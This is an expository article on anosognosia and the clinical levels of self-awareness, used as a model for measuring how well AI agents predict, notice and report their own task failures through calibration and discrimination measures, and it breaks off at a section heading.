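# Predicting, noticing and reporting one's own failures: anosognosia as a model for testing AI systems

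## Awareness of failure before, during and after a task: terms and measures

In anosognosia, brain damage makes a person unaware of their own neurological deficit. A stroke patient with a paralysed left arm may insist that the arm works. Other patients do not know that they are blind, that they have lost their memory, or that their speech makes no sense to others. The problem is also common after head injuries. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) puts the share with impaired self-awareness at 30 to 50% of patients with a moderate or severe injury, and higher in the first year. Unawareness hinders treatment, because people who see nothing wrong with themselves have little reason to practise, keep a diary for a failing memory, or stop driving.

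Clinicians classify unawareness in patients with anosognosia by when it occurs. A patient may fail to predict trouble before a task, fail to notice errors during it, or fail to report the deficit afterwards. Researchers now ask AI systems similar questions about whether a task is likely to succeed, whether it is going well, and whether it worked. They ask these mainly of agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with many steps. The comparison between patients and programs concerns measured behaviour and leaves open whether any AI system is conscious.

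### Babinski's patients

The word "anosognosia" dates from 11 June 1914, when the neurologist Joseph Babinski described two women with left hemiplegia, a paralysis of the left side of the body, to the Neurological Society in Paris. Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, reported that one of them had kept her intellect and feelings more or less intact, yet never complained of the paralysis or even mentioned it. When someone asked her to move the paralysed arm, she stayed still and said nothing, "just as if the request concerned someone else", as Azouvi and Peskine put it in English in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. According to McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, one of Babinski's patients named a backache and phlebitis (an inflamed vein) when asked exactly what her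 problem was, but denied that her left side was paralysed.

Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" for this state from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". The Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton had already described patients in the 1890s who did not know they were blind, deaf or paralysed. Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* reprints Babinski's original sentences, in which he described patients who did not know, or appeared not to know, that they were paralysed. He left open whether their ignorance was real or feigned. Later writers reserve "denial" for patients who in some sense know of their condition but will not face it.

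In 1942, the neurologist Josef Gerstmann gave a fuller description of the typical patient, which McGlynn and Schacter quote at length. The patient insists that he can walk as well as ever. When asked to lift both arms, he lifts only the healthy one, then maintains that he has lifted both. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) defines the condition similarly: patients say they can grasp an object or climb stairs, and some claim to have made movements that never took place.

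A patient like Gerstmann's is wrong both before and after an attempt, so that case alone gives no reason to distinguish the two, but other cases make the distinction necessary. Azouvi and Peskine report that Anton had already noted that a patient may admit to being paralysed on one side and still try to walk or knit. Such a patient knows about the paralysis in general but doesn't use that knowledge when a task comes up. In 1924 the French physician Joltrain described a woman with almost the reverse problem. She remembered falling and being unable to get up, but still did not believe that she was paralysed. "It is curious," she said, "it is as if I had been paralysed."

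A patient can also be aware of one deficit and unaware of another. McGlynn and Schacter cite a 76-year-old woman who knew that her memory was poor and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was paralysed. A finding about awareness therefore applies to a particular ability as well as a particular moment, and evidence from paralysed patients does not necessarily apply to people with memory or attention problems.

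### Three levels, drawn as a pyramid

The division by timing comes from head-injury rehabilitation. In *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989) separated three kinds of awareness that a brain injury can impair. Intellectual awareness is general knowledge that one has a deficit, with some understanding of what it implies. Emergent awareness is the ability to notice a difficulty or error as it happens. Anticipatory awareness is the ability to predict, before a task, that the deficit will cause difficulty.

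Suppose a man's memory has been poor since a car crash. He has intellectual awareness if he can tell an interviewer about the problem. He has emergent awareness if he realises in the supermarket that his poor memory has made him forget what he came for. He has anticipatory awareness if, before leaving home, he expects to forget and writes a list.

Crosson and colleagues arranged the three in a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base, emergent awareness above it and anticipatory awareness at the top. Each level depends on the ones below it. The supermarket example suggests why. To recognise the blank moment in the aisle as a result of his memory problem, and not as ordinary distraction, the man has to know that he has a memory problem. To expect the blank moment, he has to know about the problem and have recognised how it affects him in practice.

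Crosson and colleagues also wanted to know which remedies a given patient could use, so they sorted remedies by what triggers them. An anticipatory compensation, such as writing a list because one expects trouble on this particular shopping trip, requires the patient to foresee the problem. A recognition compensation, such as phoning home from the shop aisle, requires noticing that something has gone wrong. A situational compensation is a fixed habit, such as writing a list before every shopping trip whether or not it seems necessary, so the patient need only accept in general that there is a problem. An external compensation, such as a relative handing over the list at the door, requires no awareness. A therapist who knows the highest level of awareness a patient has reached can choose a remedy to match. Bergquist and Malec (2002) relay a warning about this scheme. Treatment will probably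 fail if the therapist has not assessed the level of awareness accurately, because the patient will not apply what they learned in the clinic to other settings.

The pyramid is also a strong empirical claim, perhaps stronger than its clinical users needed. Three abilities, each present or absent, could combine in eight ways. If every level presupposes the ones below, only four combinations can occur: no awareness, intellectual awareness alone, intellectual and emergent awareness, and all three. This rules out a patient who tells the interviewer that nothing is wrong but catches his own mistakes as he makes them.

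### Toglia and Kirk's revision

Toglia and Kirk (2000) started from the same three abilities but dropped the fixed order, arguing that a hierarchy misses too much of how patients behave. Their Dynamic Comprehensive Model of Awareness mainly distinguishes what a person knows before a task begins from the awareness that the task activates.

Sigala and colleagues match the old terms to the new scheme. General knowledge of one's own abilities and of what tasks involve, which Toglia and Kirk call metacognitive knowledge, corresponds roughly to intellectual awareness. Online awareness covers everything tied to the task at hand. It includes recognising errors as they occur, which corresponds to emergent awareness, and judging the demands of the present task, which corresponds to anticipatory awareness. Online awareness does not require sound general knowledge, so the new scheme allows for a patient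 who denies any deficit but still catches his mistakes. Clinicians call this pattern, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared, a dissociation.

The model is also "dynamic" in that a person's awareness varies with how familiar and complex the task is, the surroundings, and whether any feedback arrives. A man might foresee trouble with a new bus route but not with the accounts he has kept for twenty years. On this view, a level of awareness describes a person doing a certain task under certain conditions, so a therapist cannot rely on a single measurement.

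This flexibility makes the model harder to refute than the pyramid, because a model whose parts can fail separately, and in different combinations on different tasks, rules out much less. Neither model explains how the brain does any of this, a criticism Sigala and colleagues make of the revised version in particular. The two models differ on whether general self-knowledge must be intact before a patient can monitor a task. To answer that question, researchers have to measure all three abilities in the same people.

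### The same words for different measurements

Studies that cite these models use the labels inconsistently. O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2006), in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, count both emergent and anticipatory awareness as online. They measured anticipatory awareness by having participants predict their performance on two cognitive tests. Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, define online awareness as awareness during a task and offline awareness as reflection before or after one. A prediction made just before a test is offline by that definition.

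Terneusen and colleagues also place questionnaire scores at the anticipatory level, the top of Crosson's pyramid. Patients rate how well they manage daily activities, and researchers subtract a relative's or carer's rating from the patient's. Terneusen and colleagues reason that patients have to picture themselves in future situations to answer. O'Keeffe and colleagues used scores of this kind, including some from the same questionnaire, to measure metacognitive knowledge, which is at the base of the pyramid.

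Other papers use these terms differently. *Clinician reports of self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Mamman, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) extends online awareness to include self-monitoring after the task as well as during it. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026) treats the three levels as grades of severity, with "intellectual" as the worst form of anosognosia and "anticipatory" as the mildest. Sigala and colleagues explain that Toglia and Kirk abandoned the hierarchy, but then call the revised model hierarchical. Because the terms vary, the usable information in any of these studies is what the researchers asked the patient and when they asked it.

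"Reporting afterwards" needs the most care, because it can mean reporting whether the attempt that has just ended succeeded or whether the person has a lasting deficit. Joltrain's patient could describe the failure but not the deficit. Clinicians who interview paralysed patients allow for this case. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) used a three-point scale on which the middle score is for patients who admit that their hand did not reach the examiner's but still deny any impairment.

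An older theory, the Cognitive Awareness Model of Agnew and Morris, which Sigala and colleagues review, suggests how the two answers can differ. In this model, a person stores a record of his own abilities. A comparison process checks each performance against the record, and an updating process revises the record when the two disagree. If the comparison breaks down, the person never notices the failure. If only the updating breaks down, he notices the failure when it happens, but the record stays the same. A correct answer about one attempt is therefore poor evidence of correct beliefs about the deficit, and the reverse inference is no safer.

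### Asking an AI system for its odds

The usual way to measure an AI system's awareness of failure is to ask it for the probability of success. The system gives an advance estimate before it attempts the task, a running estimate part-way through, and an after-the-fact estimate once it has finished but before anyone has revealed the result.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected all three for coding agents, and their definition shows what the three have in common. Each is an estimate of the same quantity, the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given the information I available at that moment:

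P(agent built on M succeeds at t | I)

Only I changes across the three stages. Before the task, it consists of the task description and a view of the existing code, which the estimating agent may read and search but not run. During the task, it also includes the work so far. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were done. After the task, it includes the finished patch, the set of changes meant to solve the problem.

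The clinical and the technical terms line up by the question asked and by its timing:

| When | Question | In patients | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Will this attempt succeed? | Anticipatory awareness | Advance estimate |
| During the task | Is something going wrong? | Emergent awareness | Running estimate |
| After the attempt, result unknown | Did this attempt succeed? | Judgement of one finished attempt | After-the-fact estimate |
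| Apart from any task | What can you generally not do? | Intellectual awareness | General description of one's own abilities |

Each row pairs measures that address the same question, but it is not yet known whether they test the same ability. A patient with emergent awareness usually notices the error unprompted, whereas an agent gives a running estimate in answer to a question, which may itself prompt a check that the agent would not otherwise have made. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the estimate also comes from a separate agent on the same underlying model, which reviews work done by another copy, whereas a patient always judges his own arm.

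### Two agents and four measures

There are several ways to score estimates against outcomes, and they can give sharply different scores. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and each passes four. Agent A gives an advance estimate of 80% for every task. Agent B gives an advance estimate of 90% for the four tasks it goes on to pass and 70% for the six it goes on to fail. In the scores, p is the estimate as a fraction, and y is the outcome, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

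Overconfidence is the average of p minus the average of y. For Agent A, that is 0.80 − 0.40, or +40 percentage points. Agent B's average estimate is (4 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.78, so its overconfidence is 0.78 − 0.40, or +38 percentage points. By this measure alone, the two agents look almost equally overconfident.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen passed task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed task, with a tie counting as half. Four passes and six failures make 24 pairs of one pass and one failure. Agent B has all 24 in the right order, so its AUROC is 1.0, a perfect score. Agent A has 24 ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

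AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it works on any ranked scale of confidence, including patients' ratings. Terneusen and colleagues describe experiments by Grossner and colleagues in which people with head injuries solved pattern puzzles and rated their certainty on a six-point scale after each one. The patients did as well as healthy controls on AUROC. However, AUROC doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If Agent B had given 2% on its passes and 1% on its failures, its AUROC would still be 1.0.

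Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% should pass. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping tasks with similar estimates, finding the gap between the average estimate and the share of passes in each group, and averaging these gaps weighted by group size. Agent A has a single group with a gap of 0.40, so its error is 0.40. Agent B has two groups. Its four tasks at 90% all passed, which gives a gap of 0.10, and its six tasks at 70% all failed, which gives a gap of 0.70. Its error is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.46, which is worse than Agent A's even though Agent B's estimates separate passes from failures perfectly. The result also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Putting all of Agent B's tasks in one group would lower its error to 0.38.

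The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and an agent that always answers 50% gets 0.25. Agent A's squared errors add up to 4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64 = 4.00, which gives a score of 0.40 over ten tasks. Agent B's add up to 4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49 = 2.98, a score of about 0.30, so Agent B does better on this measure.

But the Brier score blends calibration with discrimination, and a dull enough agent can exploit the blend. Add an Agent C, which also passes four of the ten tasks and answers 40% every time:

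| | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: always 80% | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Agent B: 90% on passes, 70% on failures | +38 points | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Agent C: always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Agent C scores best on overconfidence, calibration and the Brier measure, but its estimates do not distinguish the tasks it will pass from those it will fail. Which of the three agents has the most self-knowledge therefore depends on how the estimates will be used. A supervisor who has seen a batch of Agent B's past results can set a cut-off at 80% and hand over only the tasks above it, which are the ones Agent B will pass. No cut-off or rescaling can do this for Agent A or Agent C, since each gives every task the same number. A supervisor who has no past results and takes the estimates at face value is better off with Agent C,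 whose 40% is correct on average. Agent B's estimates would have led that supervisor to hand over six tasks that it failed, each rated at 70%.

Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every language model tested was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed at. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, the running estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, were 31 points too high a quarter of the way through the task and 10 points too low at three quarters. The error shrank, but the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5. With 100 tasks, that fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lower estimates were better informed.

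Overconfidence also varies with the difficulty of the test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that 11 models were too confident on average, most of all on hard tests, but not confident enough on the easiest ones. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier tasks. A mixture of the two could bring its average error close to zero even if it still misjudged both kinds. The patient studies have a similar problem. Healthy people misjudge themselves too, and Bergquist and Malec cite research that found impaired self-awareness in about a quarter of normal adults. Patients who fail more often than their healthy controls have in effect taken a harder test, so part of any extra overconfidence may come from the difficulty and not from damage to self-awareness.

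## Brain-injured patients: three measures of awareness in the same people

O'Keeffe and colleagues studied 31 patients with traumatic brain injury (damage from a blow or jolt to the head) and 31 healthy controls. They measured each participant's general self-knowledge, as well as their ability to notice errors and predict their performance. Because all three measures came from the same people, the study directly tests whether patients must know about a deficit before they can notice their errors. Crosson's pyramid implies that they must, but Toglia and Kirk rejected this in their revision of it.

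Few studies measure awareness in several ways in the same patients. Terneusen and colleagues screened 4,658 titles for brain-imaging research on self-awareness after brain injury and kept eight studies. Only two of these compared patients' self-ratings with both a relative's ratings and the patients' performance on a task.

### A relative's rating as the yardstick

O'Keeffe and colleagues assessed general knowledge with an interview and three questionnaires. The Patient Competency Rating Scale covers how easily the patient manages daily activities, the Frontal Systems Behavioral Scale covers apathy, disinhibition and poor planning, and the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire covers everyday slips such as forgetting an appointment.

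Each questionnaire yields a discrepancy score, the patient's self-rating minus a relative's rating. If a man rates himself 125 on the competency scale, which runs from 30 to 150, and his wife rates him 95, his discrepancy is +30. He considers himself much more competent than she does. On the two questionnaires that count problems, the sign is reversed, because an unaware patient reports fewer slips than the relative does.

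The subtraction treats the relative's rating as accurate. An exhausted or gloomy relative will give lower ratings, which will make the patient look less aware even if the patient hasn't changed. Some evidence suggests that relatives are good judges. Dockree, Tarleton and colleagues (2015), in *Connecting Self-Awareness and Error-Awareness in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury*, found that relatives' ratings correlated with the errors patients made on neuropsychological tests but not with how able the patients had been before the injury, so the relatives were not simply describing the patients as they used to be.

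Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total score. A patient who overrates his ability to drive and manage money by 15 points, and underrates his ability to cook and do housework by 15, has a total discrepancy of zero.

Mood is harder to rule out. *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability Following Acquired Brain Injury* (2025) used a cut-off on the competency scale's discrepancy score to split patients into low and high awareness, and the high-awareness patients were more anxious. The discrepancy score can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Knowing about one's deficits may well cause anxiety, but anxious people may also rate themselves lower, which brings their ratings closer to the relative's and makes them look more aware.

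### Saying "hit" and guessing a score

O'Keeffe and colleagues tested emergent awareness with sustained-attention tasks in which participants had to say "hit" whenever they noticed they had made an error. In a typical task, digits appear one at a time, and the participant presses a key for every digit except one. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so participants sometimes press for that digit too. The score depends on how many of these errors the participant signals, although a complete measure would also count false alarms.

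The key presses show which responses were wrong, so researchers don't need a relative's opinion. But the participant has to notice the error, remember the instruction and say so before the next few digits arrive. A patient who says nothing may have failed at any of these steps, and the brain can respond to an error that the person never reports.

*Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020), a paper on traumatic brain injury, describes a more lifelike version. The patient does a practical task with several steps while an observer counts the errors and records whether the patient noticed each one and tried to correct it. The patient does not have to say a signal word, so this version is closer to the spontaneous noticing that clinicians have in mind.

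For anticipatory awareness, participants predicted their scores on two short tests and then took them. One was digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat back. The other was verbal fluency, the number of words a person can produce to a rule, such as a given first letter, in a limited time. The score is the error as a percentage of the prediction:

(prediction − performance) / prediction × 100

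If a patient predicts eight digits and manages six, the score is (8 − 6) / 8 × 100 = 25%. Positive scores mean that the patient expected too much. Because the formula divides by the prediction and not by the performance, an error of the same size counts more when the prediction is lower. Someone who predicts 20 words and produces 10 scores +50%, while someone who predicts 10 and produces 20 scores −100%. Scores cannot exceed +100% but have no lower limit, so a few patients who predict far too little could pull down a group's average and hide overconfidence in the rest.

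### One strong correlation and two weak ones

O'Keeffe and colleagues found a strong correlation between noticing errors and predicting performance. General knowledge did not correlate significantly with either. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two measures rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the result. Its width depends on the number of people, so the table gives the interval for a single group of 31 and for all 62 participants.

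| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval with 31 people | 95% interval with 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and noticing errors | 0.184 | −0.18 to 0.51 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| General knowledge and predicting performance | 0.009 | −0.35 to 0.36 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Noticing errors and predicting performance | 0.717 | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.82 |

The two weak correlations are poor evidence that general knowledge is independent of the other abilities. With 31 people, the true correlation between general knowledge and noticing errors could be anywhere from slightly negative to a substantial 0.51. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.3, a study of this size would have only about a 37% chance of producing a significant result. The researchers would have needed about 85 people to raise that chance to 80%.

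The evidence that the correlations differ from one another is much better. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a measure, gives p ≈ 0.01 for the difference between 0.717 and 0.184, and p < 0.001 for the difference between 0.717 and 0.009, even with 31 people. So noticing and predicting are more closely related to each other than either is to general knowledge, though the exact strength of the weaker links is unknown.

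Unreliable measurement could still explain part of this, because random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. The error can't have been very large in the two online measures, because they correlated at 0.717 with each other. There is no similar evidence for the general measure. If the interview and discrepancy scores were noisy, general knowledge could be more closely related to online awareness than it appears.

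Sustained attention probably explains some of the strong correlation between the two kinds of online awareness, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that sustained attention was associated with both. A patient whose attention drifts will miss errors, and he may also do worse than he expected on digit span, which counts as overprediction. But to account for the whole correlation, attention would have to correlate at about 0.85 with both measures, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72.

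Pooling patients with controls can also create a correlation, because patients tend to do worse on everything. A gap of one standard deviation between the groups on both measures would give a correlation of 0.2 even if the measures were unrelated within each group. Pooling alone would produce a correlation of 0.717 only if the gap were more than three standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

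Injury severity does not seem to explain who lacks awareness. O'Keeffe and colleagues divided the patients into groups with low and high self-awareness. The groups were similar in injury severity, time since injury and scores on standard neuropsychological tests. Patients with low awareness were more likely to be disinhibited and to have trouble with relationships and everyday competence.

### Frontal damage, and a second look with 62 patients

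If general and online awareness depend on different parts of the brain, damage in different places should affect them differently. Hoerold, Pender and Robertson (2013), in *Metacognitive and online error awareness deficits after prefrontal cortex lesions*, compared patients with damage to the left or right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with patients whose damage was further back. The frontal patients had poorer general awareness of their deficits and were worse at monitoring errors as they occurred. Even when they noticed an error, their bodies reacted less to it.

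General and online awareness did not correlate significantly in this study either, and Hoerold and colleagues suggest that distinct brain systems may support them. They hypothesize that general awareness depends on the frontal regions of both hemispheres, and that moment-to-moment error processing depends more on the right.

The results fit that idea but do not establish it. The strongest evidence for two systems would be a double dissociation, in which one group of patients loses general knowledge but can still notice errors, while another group has the reverse problem. Hoerold and colleagues instead found one broad region where damage was associated with both impairments. There could be two systems so close together that the same injuries tend to damage both, or one system that the two tests measure imprecisely.

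In a later study of 62 patients, Dockree and colleagues found that patients who reported fewer everyday difficulties than their relatives reported for them, or who rated themselves as more competent than their relatives did, were less likely to show awareness of their errors in the laboratory. The patients took go/no-go tests, in which they had to respond to most items, hold back on a few, and signal their errors. The analysis took other cognitive abilities into account, so the link is unlikely to arise only because some patients were more impaired overall.

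This result is compatible with that of O'Keeffe and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. A true correlation of 0.3 lies well inside the interval around 0.184, and would be significant about 37% of the time with 31 people and about 66% of the time with 62. It is therefore unsurprising that a moderate link could be significant in one study but not in another half its size. The two studies also share authors, including Dockree, and used the same basic approach, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation than it would be for unrelated laboratories.

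Dockree and colleagues expected poor error detection to limit how far a patient's general knowledge of his deficits can recover, because a patient who does not notice his errors has no reason to revise his view of himself, as in Agnew and Morris's model. The data are consistent with this, but they are correlations, so the influence could also run the other way. A patient who already knows that his attention is poor may watch more carefully for mistakes, as Crosson's pyramid would suggest.

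The laboratory measure of emergent awareness was whether patients noticed their own wrong key presses. Of the measures that Dockree and colleagues examined, it was the only one that predicted performance on the modified six-element test, a fairly realistic test of planning in which patients have to divide their time among several tasks.

### Self-ratings before and after a set of tests

Patients' general knowledge of their own abilities can also be checked against test scores, without asking a relative. *Assessing prospective and retrospective metacognitive accuracy following traumatic brain injury remotely across cognitive domains* (Bourke, Trender and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for 111 patients and 84 controls, who took up to eight short tests on their own smartphones. Before the tests, participants rated their memory and attention from 0 to 100. After each test, they rated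 how well they had done.

Bourke and colleagues call the earlier ratings "prospective", but participants were describing their memory and attention in general, whereas O'Keeffe's participants predicted their scores on a particular test. An inaccurate description reflects poor general self-knowledge, even when it is given before a task, so it is weak evidence about anticipatory awareness.

The controls' ratings of their own memory rose with their scores on a test of remembering pictures and their positions on a grid (slope 6.83, 95% interval 2.91 to 10.76). The slope for patients was 1.37, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−1.77 to 4.51). The difference between the slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the patients' ratings were less informative about their memory than the controls' ratings were.

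The result for attention is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Bourke and colleagues report that ratings tracked performance in controls but not in patients. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely the two were related (p = 0.42), and ratings did rise with performance across all participants. A relation detected in only one group may be equally strong in both, so only the memory result supports the finding that patients lack insight.

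After the tests, the patients overrated themselves relative to the controls. Bourke and colleagues rescaled each performance to run from 0 to 100 and subtracted it from the participant's rating. The difference averaged +2.65 for patients and −8.41 for controls. Only the gap of about 11 points between the groups is informative. The averages themselves don't show that the patients were accurate or that the controls were too modest, because the ratings and performance scores measured different things. Participants rated how well they had done compared with other people, whereas the performance score was a percentage of the maximum or, for reaction times, a position within the sample's range. Someone who scores 70% on a test where 70% is average could correctly rate himself at 50 and still appear to underrate himself by 20 points.

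That gap came mostly from the patients' poor performance. They did worse than controls on six of the eight tests, but their confidence was significantly lower on only one, the memory test. The patients may have failed to notice how badly they were doing, or they may look overconfident only because the tests were harder for them. The right comparison would be with healthy people who scored as badly as the patients. Bourke and colleagues also had too few participants to separately examine those who performed poorly but were highly confident. Each test had only one rating, so the data can't show whether patients could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

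The patients seem to have recognised that they did poorly on the memory test without having an accurate general picture of their memory. Their general ratings of their memory had almost no relation to their scores. After the test, though, they were less confident than the controls, in line with their poorer results, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they overrated themselves. The design of the test may have helped the patients, because it became harder and ended only when the participant had failed three times in a row.

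The sample limits what we can conclude about severe unawareness. Of the 58 patients whose records show whether and for how long they had lost consciousness, 49 had either stayed conscious or been unconscious for no more than half an hour. The patients were on average about 14 years older than the controls, although adjusting for age and education made little difference to most of the results. In both groups, people in a lower mood underrated their performance more, which supports the concern that self-ratings partly reflect mood.

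### Which abilities come apart

These studies support a partial separation between general self-knowledge and awareness during a task. Dockree and colleagues' result makes complete independence unlikely, but with a modest correlation, the two abilities would still not match in many patients. If the true correlation between general self-knowledge and noticing errors were 0.184 and both were normally distributed, about 22% of patients would be in the lower half for self-knowledge and the upper half for noticing errors. If the correlation were 0.51, the top of the interval, the share would be about 16%, or five patients in a group of 31.

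This is evidence against the strict form of the pyramid but does not refute it, because a patient in the lower half for general knowledge may still know enough to meet the pyramid's requirement. Either way, a clinician cannot reliably predict from an interview whether a particular patient will catch his own mistakes.

Sigala and colleagues also report that relatives' comparisons, performance-based measures, interviews and clinicians' ratings correlate only moderately, and that awareness of errors on a task and awareness of everyday functioning "do not always converge". *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial* found limited evidence on how self-prediction and online measures relate to the wider unawareness that disrupts treatment.

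However, the separation might partly reflect a difference between questionnaires and tests. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) gave people a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking, then measured how well their confidence matched their answers. The questionnaire gave consistent results, but people who rated their monitoring more highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on pattern puzzles, and some other measures showed no relation. O'Keeffe's discrepancy scores are less exposed to this problem because they also take a relative's view into account, but half of each score is still a self-rating on a form. To rule the problem out, researchers would need to measure general knowledge and online awareness with the same kind of question about the same ability.

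There is much less support for separating prediction from noticing. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' data, the two had a correlation of 0.717, even though participants predicted their scores on memory and word tests and signalled their errors on attention tasks. Using different tasks would normally weaken the correlation, because self-monitoring may fail for one kind of task and survive for another. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, found that patients with damage at the very front of the brain were poor at judging their own perception but could still judge their own memory.

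A strong correlation across a group does not rule out exceptions. At a correlation of 0.717, about a quarter of people would be in the upper half for one ability and the lower half for the other. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction in humans*, may have found such exceptions when they compared five patients with damage to the middle part of the frontal lobes with 19 healthy people. The patients reported and corrected their errors about as accurately as the controls, but they were worse at predicting them. The finding is fragile because it rests on only five patients, and rapidly predicting single errors may have little in common with guessing a test score in advance. Still, it suggests that a specific injury can impair one ability and spare the other, even though the two usually decline together.

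## Stroke patients who recognise a failed action and then predict success again

Noticing errors and predicting performance usually decline together after a head injury, but some paralysed stroke patients recognise a failure and then predict success again within minutes. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) asked patients who were unaware of their paralysis to try two-handed tasks, such as putting on gloves. Most rated the attempt as worse than they had expected. When the examiner then asked how well they would do on another try, many raised their rating again. One patient, who was sure of being able to put on gloves, said "I just could not do it now" and added that at home it "would be no problem".

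### How examiners test for unawareness of paralysis

The most widely used bedside test is a scale from 0 to 3 that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, by Aimola Davies, White and Davies, describes the procedure. The examiner first asks a general question about the patient's complaints, then a specific one about the strength of the limbs, and finally demonstrates the paralysis, for instance by raising the arm and letting it drop to the bed. A patient scores 0 for mentioning the paralysis in response to the general question, 1 for mentioning it only in response to the specific question, 2 for acknowledging it only after the demonstration, and 3 for never acknowledging it.

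The measured rate of anosognosia depends heavily on the cut-off score. In a 2005 study by Baier and Karnath, 12 of 128 recent stroke patients scored 2 or 3, and another 17 scored 1. Sixteen of those 17 had answered the general question by naming another symptom, then agreed at once that a limb was weak when the examiner mentioned it. They apparently knew about the paralysis but were thinking about something else. Including everyone who scored 1 would raise the rate from 9% to 23%, so many researchers now require a score of at least 2.

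A patient who scores 2 has something like emergent awareness, but the scale does not record whether the admission lasts. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Willanger, Danielsen and Ankerhus of 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Eleven admitted difficulty only after trying to move the affected limb, and most of them soon lost this insight. Another 14 still denied the problem after at least three demonstrations.

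Repeating the interview does not reliably show whether an insight has lasted, because patients can learn the expected answers without believing them. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes four equivalent sets of questions for use at different points in the experiment to guard against this. Awareness also fluctuates. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a patient may answer appropriately and lapse into unawareness moments later.

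### Judging oneself and judging someone else

Patients who admit they are paralysed may still misjudge what they can do. Aimola Davies and colleagues cite an 89-year-old woman who rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten but insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her. This kind of error is more common than outright denial. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 paralysed patients. Of the 42 with right-hemisphere damage, 12 were unaware that their arm was paralysed and 22 were unaware of the consequences for everyday activities.

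Marcel and colleagues measured such expectations with questions like "In your present state, how well can you tie a knot?", which patients answered on a scale from zero (not at all) to ten (as well as usual). They then had patients attempt some of the tasks, which is a necessary check. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe a man with a paralysed right side who said he could tie a knot, then did so using only his left hand. An examiner who had relied on the question alone would have mistaken his correct prediction for an overestimate.

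Marcel and colleagues also asked patients how well the examiner would manage if he were in their present state. Some patients gave themselves a high rating and the examiner a low one. These patients evidently had the information needed for a realistic prediction but did not use it when the question was about themselves. However, Berti and colleagues had asked a similar pair of questions in 1996 and found no difference between the answers.

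Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, later used a real patient as the comparison. They asked 12 patients with anosognosia whether they could do things such as driving a car or cutting meat. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they asked the same questions about another paralysed patient, who was sitting opposite in a wheelchair. Four of the 12 misjudged only themselves, while seven misjudged both people. The wheelchair may have helped the four by giving them a visible reason to expect difficulty, but Marcel's patients had no such cue when they judged the examiner. The third-person question therefore seems to reveal hidden knowledge in a minority of patients.

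### A battery of 40 items

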